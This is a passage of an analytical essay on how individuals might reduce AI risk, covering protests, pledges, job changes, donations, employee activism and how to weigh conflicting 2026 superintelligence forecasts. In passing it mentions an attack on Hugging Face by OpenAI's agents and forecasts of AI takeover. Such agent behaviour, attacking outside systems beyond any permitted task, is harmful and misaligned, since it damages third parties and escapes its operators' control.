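Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike, William Saunders and Steven Adler later left OpenAI, all with public concerns about safety. Adding Sharma and Coxon gives a rough count of seven such AI researchers. Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, attracted much attention, but none of the six before Coxon set off a comparable rush in Congress. By paddo's count, Coxon's post had 28 times as many views as Leike's.

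One in seven would be a high success rate, and the true rate is probably lower. All seven had left well-known companies, and their departures were newsworthy enough to be remembered. The count should also include researchers who resigned quietly or whose posts only a few hundred people read.

For people outside the industry, nobody has a list. Suppose that each year 10,000 of them do something brave and public about AI, and that one succeeds on a scale that reduces the risk by 100 microdooms. If the rest achieve nothing, the average effect is

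100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01 microdooms

or 80 expected lives among people alive today. (The figures are invented.) Someone who thinks only of the successful case will overestimate her own prospects 10,000 times. Someone who thinks only of the 9,999 failures will wrongly conclude that the effort is worthless. The average would also fall if some of the attempts did harm, as violent ones could.

Attempts that seem to fail may still help later ones succeed. Yudkowsky had warned about AI for years "with little luck", according to the L.A. Times article *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026). But his book with Soares had already won over Casar, so at least one lawmaker needed less persuading when Coxon's post appeared.

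### What protests have achieved

A protest lets people see how many others share their concern, so it is a natural way to lower thresholds. The effect is hard to measure because large protests happen in places where many people already agree with the protesters. If those places later vote the protesters' way, they might have done so without the protest.

The economists Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag, Stan Veuger and David Yanagizawa-Drott avoided this problem in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013). They studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places. The weather on one day has nothing to do with local politics, so after allowing for how often it usually rains in each place, the researchers could compare rainy and dry places almost as if they had assigned the size of each rally at random.

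Where the weather was good, the local movement was stronger afterwards, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 congressional elections. Members of Congress from those districts also voted more conservatively. The researchers estimated that each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote, so the rallies must have influenced people who did not attend.

This is some of the best evidence that ordinary people can affect politics by attending rallies, but it has limits. Rain may have affected local news coverage of a rally, or how cheerful it looked, as well as attendance. The Tea Party also had wealthy backers, sympathetic television coverage and a political party ready to receive its votes, while concern about AI is spread across both parties. Researchers chose to study the Tea Party because it had become important, which is another example of survivorship bias.

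The campaign for a nuclear freeze is closer to the AI case because it concerned a technology that could kill most of humanity. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg wrote the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, asking the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She had rare expertise by then, but she had entered the field as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm and only later studied arms control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

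Her proposal gave scattered local groups one demand that everyone could understand. On 12 June 1982, up to a million people rallied in New York's Central Park. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution calling for a freeze the following year. But the two governments never adopted a freeze, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed the idea, won re-election in a landslide in 1984.

Three years later, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues that the peace movement pushed Reagan towards negotiation. Another historian, Paul Lettow, emphasises Reagan's long-standing wish to get rid of nuclear weapons, and other accounts give most of the credit to Gorbachev. Historians still disagree, forty years later, about what a million people in a park achieved, so nobody should expect to measure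 the effect of one marcher.

### The AI protests so far

Protests about AI have been far smaller than the one in Central Park. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a rally held by a group called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, according to Transformer. Even the upper figure is about one five-thousandth of the Central Park crowd.

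After Coxon's resignation, the campaign group Irreplaceable called a national walkout for 20 October to demand a freeze on AI. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, including the Women's March, the environmental Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United. Most of them don't specialise in AI, so their members are people earlier protests had not reached. The list does not show how many people walked out.

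In early December the same group began a campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze, with a budget of at least a million dollars. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that halting frontier development would give Congress time to write good laws. He expects opposition to regulation to collapse suddenly once it starts to weaken. Such a collapse is possible under Granovetter's and Kuran's models, but nobody could tell in advance whether it was about to happen.

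None of these protests has produced a freeze. They may still have helped by showing worried people that others share their concern and by bringing new organisations into the campaign. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of AI companies, told AP she was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier, partly because the public had become more engaged, though she did not single out protests as the reason.

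### Promising to act if others do

Someone who would join a crowd of 100,000 may not want to stand outside a government building with 11 other people. An assurance contract addresses this by asking people to promise to act on the condition that enough others promise too. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way, taking backers' money only if a project reaches its target.

Granovetter's second crowd shows why this can help. When people had to act one after another, only one person joined, because nobody had a threshold of 1. But each of the 100 would be willing to take part if they knew the other 99 would too. An organiser could ask them all to sign a pledge that takes effect only when all 100 have signed, so that nobody has to go first and the missing threshold doesn't stop the others from joining.

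MIRI is using this method for a planned march on Washington against superintelligent AI, which it will hold if 100,000 people pledge to come. Signing takes a minute and doesn't commit anyone to marching in a small crowd. It is one of the easiest ways for a person with no money, expertise or audience to help make a large protest possible.

The value of one more signature depends on how likely it is to be the one that reaches the target, as with the batches of chickens in Kagan's example. If the final number of other signatures is equally likely to be anything from 50,000 to 150,000, a signer adds one marcher in expectation, the same as if she turned up to march, but without the risk of being there alone. If the total is stuck far below the target, her signature will almost certainly trigger nothing. She can still improve the odds by asking friends to sign, and check the count before deciding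 how much effort to put in.

A pledge is also easier to make than to keep. If one signer in five travelled to Washington, the march would draw 20,000 people. A high target makes a poor turnout less embarrassing but also makes the march less likely to happen. If the total stays low for months, lawmakers will take it as a sign that few people care enough to come.

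## Changing jobs, volunteering and giving small sums

People who want to do more than sign a pledge can look for a job in AI safety, volunteer for a campaign a few evenings a month, or donate money. What they add depends on who, if anyone, would otherwise have filled the job, done the volunteer work or given the money.

### Who gets a job in AI safety

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the latest count of the field, found about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. The figure for 2022 was about 400. One reader objected that the count missed dozens of organisations. It also leaves out researchers who split their time between safety and other topics, so the true number was probably higher.

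Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships, in which they do research for a few months under an experienced mentor. Many fellowships accepted fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to an unpublished count from spring 2026. Even so, between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows were due to finish in 2026, about twice the number of people who worked in the whole field a year earlier. Unless the field grows very fast, many of them will not find jobs in it.

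MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, reports that 80 per cent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. But people good enough to win a place might have found such work anyway. An audit of 17 training programmes, advertised beside the online post *Donate less to AI safety*, found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. The programmes that mentioned whether participants would have found such work anyway had only asked the participants themselves.

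Fellowships favour people with a research background. A project manager has few to apply for and usually needs personal contacts to get a first job in the field. Government posts may require a particular citizenship, and many policy jobs are in Washington or Brussels. Selectors also receive thousands of applications and have little time for each, so they turn away some good people more or less by chance. An applicant can therefore infer little about her ability from a single rejection.

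### What a new hire adds

An employer who does not hire one person usually hires another. Because of this replaceability, a hire's effect is the difference between her work and the next candidate's.

*Example.* An organisation that tests AI models needs a manager. Bea would do 10 units of useful work a year, and Carl, the next-best applicant, would do 9. (The figures are invented.) If the organisation would otherwise hire Carl, Bea adds only 1 unit. If it would sooner leave the post empty, she adds all 10. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it would leave the post empty. Her expected effect is then

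0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 units

If Carl takes another safety job that nobody else would have filled, Bea can add part of the value of his work there to her sum. She must subtract the good she did in her old job, unless her replacement there does it just as well. She should also doubt her estimate of the gap between herself and Carl, because even the best hiring tests predict performance only moderately well.

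Bea makes a large difference if suitable people are scarce, because the job would otherwise go unfilled. AI safety has such a shortage, even though openings for generalists can attract hundreds of applicants, because almost none of them meet the employer's requirements. The hardest people to find include senior researchers who can train others, heads of operations, and people who understand both the technology and government. Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world decide which AI safety projects get grants. A good head of operations may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers, in which case much of their effect is also due to her.

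This partly supports the powerlessness claim, since most of these people have rare expertise. An accountant with no background in AI can also get a job at one of the larger organisations, which hire finance staff from outside the field. But these organisations then have plenty of other accountants to choose from, and an outsider is often easiest to replace in the jobs she can get most easily.

Research management may be an exception. Research managers are scarce, and a good one does not have to be an outstanding researcher. Someone who has spent ten years running teams in another science could be hard to replace once she has learned the field.

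### The appeal to spend 2027 on AI safety

On 30 November 2026, 80,000 Hours published an appeal by Luisa Rodriguez, one of its podcast hosts, to people who fear that superintelligence may be only a year or two away. She asked those who could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. Those included people working on malaria or animal welfare, though she found it painful to ask them to leave that work.

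Rodriguez takes her account of what most needs doing from Claire Zabel, who works for Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder. Zabel thinks most people should do one of these:

- influence AI companies, either as employees or by putting pressure on them from outside
- influence policy that can move very fast
- do safety research that can pay off quickly.

The work includes testing AI models, campaigning for state laws and telling the public what AI companies are doing. Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of the biggest funders of 80,000 Hours and also funds some of the groups she recommends. Zabel works for Coefficient Giving, so the list is not independent of her employer, but that is no reason to dismiss it.

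She acknowledges that employers want people who already understand the field and can work without much direction. Her colleagues who advise career changers say that people "reasonably often" drop out once they see how much work it takes. She asks people to try anyway because the stakes are so high.

A reader can't decide from the stakes alone whether she should try to change jobs. If, to use invented figures again, ten people each spend three months trying to switch and one succeeds, the field gains one worker for two and a half years of combined effort. That could be well worth it if the person who succeeds is hard to replace, but a poor use of time if the other nine left useful work to try.

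Application deadlines are another obstacle. By October 2026, many training programmes had closed applications for their winter courses, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Most programmes run once or twice a year, so someone who read the appeal in December might have to wait months for the next one, but most let people sign up to hear when applications open.

Rodriguez also describes a way to start with less financial risk. Her colleague Luca noticed that people had trouble finding AI safety jobs and built a website to match them with employers. The site led to his job at 80,000 Hours. With a side project like this, someone can show employers what they can do without resigning first. If the project fails, they have lost some evenings, which is easier for people without savings to bear than losing a salary.

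### What volunteers find

Campaign groups turn almost nobody away, so a volunteer is less replaceable than most job applicants. If she does not organise a meeting in her town, there may be no meeting. Nearly all of her work would otherwise go undone, though it may not amount to much, and new volunteers also take up organisers' time. One American group especially wants people who can give time regularly and lead a team, and it values people in states that vote early in presidential primaries.

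The fullest recent guide to such groups is *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026). The groups wrote most of the entries themselves, and nobody independently checked their claims, so it is more useful as a directory than as evidence of what they achieve. Vael Gates argues that too few people are acting on what is probably a short opportunity to slow AI down, and that grassroots groups have received far too little money. Gates thinks this shortage discourages groups from attempting ambitious projects. Gates once founded a grassroots group, and so has experience of this work and sympathy for it.

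Volunteers need somebody to coordinate them, and that takes money. *One year of PauseAI UK* acknowledged that the group had funding only until the end of June 2026, and a reader put the sum it needed at £25,000. A reader of another PauseAI appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, asked what the group was telling its volunteers, who might spend months on projects that depended on an office funded only until October.

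Volunteers also run into quarrels. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, and it grew into a network of local chapters. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) describes PauseAI US, led by the biologist Holly Elmore, as a separate organisation. In autumn 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten reported that the two had recently "split acrimoniously". It sided with the global organisation and called the Americans "hostile and annoying", but didn't explain the dispute. Elmore has written in defence of infighting. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, she accused Yudkowsky of alienating people her group needs to reach.

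Astral Codex Ten suggests that an American who wants to help ask the global group about its plans for the United States, join PauseAI US despite its faults, or join StopTheRace, a smaller group. The choice may matter less than it seems, because a volunteer spends most of her time with a local chapter. She would learn more by attending one meeting than by studying the quarrel.

She may also find herself among people with quite different worries. Before a StopTheRace protest in San Francisco in July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* told readers to expect about half the crowd to come from groups opposed to data centres. Someone worried about extinction could be standing next to someone worried about electricity bills, and a movement has to accept such differences if it is to become large.

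### Where $500 goes furthest

Much of the charitable money for AI safety comes from a few very rich donors. Coefficient Giving probably supplies more than half of it. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

If someone gives Redwood $500 that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have supplied, Redwood can do no more than before, and Coefficient Giving has $500 left for something else. The gift is then worth only as much as the last $500 Coefficient Giving spends. It may be worth less if that money goes unspent, and *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* reports that grantmakers are already struggling to spend what they have. More money is probably coming, since Anthropic's shares began trading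 in autumn 2026 and many of its employees want to give.

Small donors still have an advantage where law or ignorance keeps large donors out. The clearest case is donations to candidates for Congress. In the 2025–26 election cycle, one person could give a federal candidate at most $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across the primary and the general election. (The Federal Election Commission adjusts the limit for inflation every two years, and only US citizens and permanent residents may give.) In the primary, a billionaire can therefore give a candidate's campaign only seven times as much as someone who gives $500.

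The billionaire can also give without limit to a super PAC, a political group that may support a candidate but may not coordinate its spending with the campaign. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that super PACs that favour AI safety had become a major source of election money by October 2026. They need small gifts less than a candidate does, because she can spend the campaign's own money as she thinks best, on staff or travel as well as advertisements.

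US charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying. Another kind of nonprofit, the 501(c)(4), can lobby freely, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxable income. *Stop donating to AI safety research* explains that these groups can get very little money from private foundations or corporate matching schemes. In 2025, the AI industry spent over $100 million on lobbying the federal government, while the largest AI safety group of this kind spent $310,000.

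The tax rule makes giving to a lobbying group more expensive than giving to a charity. A donor who saves 24 cents in tax on each dollar given to charity can give a charity $500 at a cost of $380, while a lobbying group would receive only $380 for the same cost. The lobbying group is still the better choice if each dollar does at least 32% more good there (500 ÷ 380 ≈ 1.32).

Very small projects are the third opportunity for small donors, because they can cost a large funder more to assess than to fund. Some funding for them does exist. In summer 2026 the website grantmaking.ai offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for projects to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. But a donor may know a local organiser no funder has heard of. Mowshowitz thinks people should give where they have such knowledge, since the best widely known opportunities probably have money already.

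The table compares a gift of $500 to each. The candidate's budget is invented.

| Recipient | Sum for comparison | $500 as a share | Could a large funder have paid instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $36 million grant | 1 in 72,000 | Yes, easily |
| Candidate for Congress | $2 million campaign | 1 in 4,000 | Only up to the legal limit |
| Largest AI safety lobbying group | $310,000 of lobbying | 1 in 620 | Rich individuals could, but most foundations could not |
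| Very small project | $5,000 | 1 in 10 | Yes, if it knew of the project |

Funding a larger share of a project is not always better, since a tenth of a newsletter nobody reads does less good than a tiny part of research that prevents a disaster. The table shows only where $500 is least likely to replace money that would have come anyway, and the donor still has to judge whether the work is any good. With the midterms over, most federal candidates will not face voters again until 2028, so a state race or a lobbying group may be able to use a political donation sooner.

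Sometimes the number of donors matters as well as the amount they give. The Secure AI Project, which campaigns for state laws, was keen to have individual donors "at any amount" because they would show broad support, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. So $10 from each of 50 people may help it more than $500 from one person.

Small donors are also less tied to the AI industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of the largest funders hold much of their wealth in AI. If AI companies' shares collapsed, safety groups could lose several funders at once, while a thousand monthly gifts from nurses and teachers would be more likely to continue.

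### Employees without seniority

People who already work at AI companies can help without changing jobs. Zabel thinks that how they speak up might matter more than anything else they do there.

The effect of resigning in protest, like that of taking a job, depends on who else would fill the position. Mowshowitz recounts in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Robert O'Callahan left Google in 2026 because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Google can look for another chip engineer, so his departure slows the work only by the time the search takes and any difference in skill, and his public explanation for leaving may have had more effect.

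A company can't easily replace a large part of its research staff, so junior employees acting together have power that none of them has alone. Objections from OpenAI's staff helped persuade Greg Brockman to drop a political donation. Later, after the heads of the leading companies agreed in September 2026 that they should "pace the frontier", Pamela Mishkin organised the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to hold them to it, according to Astral Codex Ten. Cassie Pritchard began trying to form a union concerned with safety. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also joined public campaigns on AI policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

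Staff at AI companies have reason to be careful. When Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published interviews with AI company staff about the risk of extinction, most of those interviewed had already left. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to cultural pressure on current employees, and sometimes to a lack of permission. In October, 80,000 Hours (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three people who were working to keep its models' behaviour open to monitoring. A month later, 80,000 Hours complained of "fresh clauses gagging staff" in the industry.

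California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI companies from punishment for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone in the company with the power to investigate. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law does not cover posts on X, so someone in Coxon's position could not have relied on it for what he did.

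An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a superior. It is little help if the company is doing something dangerous but legal. A 1935 federal labour law protects most private-sector workers, unionised or not, who act together over pay and working conditions, though it excludes supervisors. A group that objects to a new gagging clause has a fairly strong claim to this protection, while one that demands slower development has a weaker claim because its main concern is public safety rather than its own working conditions.

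These laws give an employee grounds for a claim after she is dismissed, but they cannot stop the company from dismissing her, and the claim may take years. An employee who is thinking of speaking out should therefore see a lawyer before she copies a document or posts anything.

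## How far to trust one's own judgement

Anyone who considers leaving or risking a job because of AI relies on the beliefs that she has little time left to act and that she can make a difference. A person who does nothing usually thinks at least one of these is false. Someone could correctly expect superintelligence in 2027 and still be badly mistaken about what her resignation would achieve.

She can't observe the date, so she has to rely on forecasts, and the forecasters disagree.

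### The forecasts of November 2026

Several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines sharply in November 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones. (An intelligence explosion is AI improving itself faster and faster.) Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved his estimate of when AI will be able to take over all AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

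In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the companies don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects most of this to take much longer. He and Kokotajlo compared their views in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, had questioned its expert panel in April and May 2026, and the panel gave an even later date.

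| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI does all AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project team | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% within a year |
| Erdil | AI speeds up its own development enormously without more computing power | 10–20% within three years |
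| Erdil | Full automation | As likely as not by 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The dates differ partly because the forecasts are about different events. AI could take over AI research while still being worse than a good accountant or lawyer at parts of their jobs, and the institute's panel would not count that as artificial general intelligence. Kokotajlo and Christiano also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If a treaty stopped the work next spring, their predictions would turn out false, but that would not show they had misjudged the technology.

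The panel's median of 2050 also leaves out the possibility that such AI never arrives this century. The typical expert put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at 80 per cent. Someone who gave both typical answers would put the chance of its arriving by 2050 at 40 per cent:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The experts answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before METR reported on Anthropic, so some of them might give earlier dates now.

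Kokotajlo thinks AI is more than 50 per cent likely to begin runaway self-improvement within about three years, while Erdil puts the chance of the same event at 10 to 20 per cent. Both work in the field and know each other's arguments.

Forecasts also change as people repeat them. In his Hinton Lectures, Christiano put the chance of a takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, according to 80,000 Hours. He attached no year to that figure. Someone who tells a friend that Christiano sees an even chance of a takeover next year overstates his estimate about fivefold. According to Mother Jones, most people who fear a takeover think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

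### What METR found at Anthropic

The AI Futures Project team said that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* influenced them more than any other piece of evidence. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company for the assessment, which it published on 5 November. Its researchers held about 15 interviews and examined data on unreleased models.

The researchers measured progress with an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence they had seen, the researchers judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

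The result depends on the method of analysis. Reasonable alternatives gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to mark, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the speed-up could grow as AI takes over more of the research.

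Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, with some saying that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

METR already had a reason to distrust such answers. In an earlier trial, experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. They believed the tools made them faster, but METR (2025) found that they took 19 per cent longer when using them. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it provides little evidence about today's tools, but it is good evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds up their own work or slows it down.

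Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

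A reader therefore has to decide how far to trust METR. It takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission to see their data. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic offered one of the report's co-authors a job during the project, and the co-author declined. METR still criticised Anthropic, saying that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In a separate review of the same risk report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have passed the company's own early warning threshold.

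### The case for a slower pace

OpenAI then published more detailed data of its own. It found that its progress had sped up only slightly by a measure similar to METR's.

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that real research is much harder to automate than tests suggest. He looked at the length of task in OpenAI's own work that its models could complete 80 per cent of the time. That length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in Kokotajlo's best-known scenario or an extension of METR's charts. Naam thinks tests favour tidy problems that a computer can mark, while real work is messy.

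Naam uses little data from Anthropic, because it has released less. So METR could be right about Anthropic while Naam is right about OpenAI.

METR's finding also doesn't by itself imply superintelligence in 2027. That would require the speed-up to sustain itself, with better AI producing still better AI many times over before the gains run out. METR saw no shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times. Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over how long AI would keep producing better AI. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that this would continue for long.

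METR has given outsiders fairly good reason to believe that one leading company has sped up, but much weaker reason to believe that superintelligence will arrive in any particular year.

### Forecasts that moved both ways

Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed direction more than once. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by early 2028. His own best guess at the time was somewhat later than the date in the title, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

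In December 2025 the group released a new model (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news reports about the change contained substantial errors.

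By April 2026 Kokotajlo was shortening his timeline again. His median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The forecast for 2027 came in November and is for a more demanding milestone.

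Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and Kokotajlo has done so in public. But if his predicted date can move by more than a year in three months, nobody should treat it as accurate to within a few months.

### When equally informed people disagree

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In 2007 David Christensen gave the example of two friends who each work out the shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and in the past both have been right equally often. Christensen thinks each should now be about as confident in the other's answer as in her own.

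Adam Elga proposed a general rule the same year. When you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself of being right in such a disagreement, before learning who got which answer. With a peer, that chance is 50 per cent. Elga argued that the disagreement itself can't give you a reason to favour your own side. If it could, you could conclude that you were the better judge just by comparing answers with a friend and assuming she was wrong whenever you disagreed.

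Thomas Kelly replied that this leaves out the evidence. Suppose the available evidence supports a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2030. Ana studies it carefully and says 20 per cent, while Boris makes a mistake and says 80 per cent. If they split the difference, both end up at 50 per cent, even though Ana read the evidence correctly. Kelly thinks they should treat the disagreement as one more piece of evidence, added to what they already had, so Ana should raise her estimate a little and Boris should lower his a lot.

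Kelly's rule is hard to apply here because Boris also thinks he read the evidence correctly. The rule helps most when people can go back and check the reasoning, as the friends can with a calculator. Someone trying to predict when superintelligence will arrive can't check the parts of METR's report that Anthropic removed, but she can still check some things, such as whether two forecasters are predicting the same event.

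### How much modesty?

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written on catastrophic risks, took modesty further in his 2017 online essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He argued that on most questions a person should give almost no weight to the view she herself finds most persuasive, and should adopt something close to the expert consensus.

He separated two probabilities that people often confuse. The first is how likely a claim seems from your own study of it. The second is how likely you think it is after allowing for what everyone else believes. A forecaster can tell colleagues the first, so that they learn from her thinking, and use the second to decide what to do. On this view, the nurse from the start of this report, who reached 50 per cent after a month's reading, could honestly report that figure and still not bet her savings on it.

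Yudkowsky attacked this kind of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also from 2017. He argued that experts can be wrong for years if the people able to correct them gain nothing by doing so. He had thought the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was too tight, and he believed later events proved him right. When standard light therapy didn't cure his wife's winter depression, he filled their home with far more bright bulbs than doctors recommend, and it seemed to help.

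He also argued that people can't avoid using their own judgement, because they have to decide who the experts are. He suspected that much modesty comes from a fear of claiming more status than one has. He proposed concentrating instead on the details of each problem and learning from being wrong.

Yudkowsky could learn from the results of both his examples, and he chose the examples already knowing those results. Someone forecasting superintelligence may get no useful feedback until it is too late to act. But Lewis's rule applies only when experts agree, and they disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. The most a modest person can do is take the range of opinion seriously and give little weight to her own estimate.

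### Combining three forecasts

*Example.* Three equally well-informed people give the chance that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2028. They say 80, 30 and 10 per cent. (The figures are invented.) The simple average is

(80 + 30 + 10) ÷ 3 = 40 per cent

Another method averages the logarithms of the odds, which comes to the same thing as multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root. A chance of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1. The other two are 3 to 7 and 1 to 9:

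4 × 3/7 × 1/9 ≈ 0.19

The cube root of 0.19 is about 0.575, and odds of 0.575 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 37 per cent (0.575 ÷ 1.575).

The choice of method hardly matters here, but it matters a great deal when somebody is nearly certain. If one person says 10 per cent and another says 1 in 10,000, the simple average is about 5 per cent, while averaging log odds gives 0.33 per cent. Averaging log odds treats a very confident forecaster as having very strong evidence. When nobody could have evidence that strong, the simple average is safer.

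In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested such methods on forecasts of political events. Averaging the log odds and then moving the result further from 50 per cent worked better than taking a simple average. This makes sense if each forecaster knows something the others don't, because their combined evidence is then stronger than any one person's.

The short-timeline forecasts of November 2026 overlap too much to count as independent opinions. The AI Futures Project relied heavily on METR's report. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote that Christiano's interview had added to his reasons for expecting great changes within months, and that Christiano's words "carry considerable weight". Häggström may be right to defer to him, but anyone who then counts Häggström's view as another independent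 opinion is counting part of Christiano's opinion twice.

### Who counts as a peer

Anyone pooling forecasts has to decide whose to include, and AI experts have been wrong in both directions. Some have overestimated how fast AI would progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need them.

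Other experts have underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6 per cent. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, put it at 2.3 per cent. AI models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team did not expect to find a substantial speed-up at Anthropic. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration that followed.

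Building AI and predicting its progress are different skills, and someone who is good at predicting elections may know too little about AI. The best guide to a forecaster's reliability is a record of dated predictions about AI. Kokotajlo has one of the better records. In 2021 he published a forecast of the next five years that Astral Codex Ten later judged mostly right. But one good forecast is a small sample, and people noticed it because it was good.

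Christensen adds that you have to judge the other person's reliability without relying on the point in dispute. So you can't dismiss Erdil as naive simply because he expects superintelligence later than you do, or Kokotajlo as an alarmist simply because he expects it sooner.

Elga made an exception for harder cases such as abortion, where people often disagree about a whole set of related moral questions and so may never have seen each other as peers. Disagreements about AI can be similar. Someone who thinks current systems lack a basic ability to learn will disagree with Kokotajlo about automation, jobs and alignment as well as dates. Elga's exception is reasonable, but a group can use it to ignore everyone outside it. If everyone a person considers a peer agrees with her, she should suspect that she chose them for that reason.

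### The same standard for one's own effect

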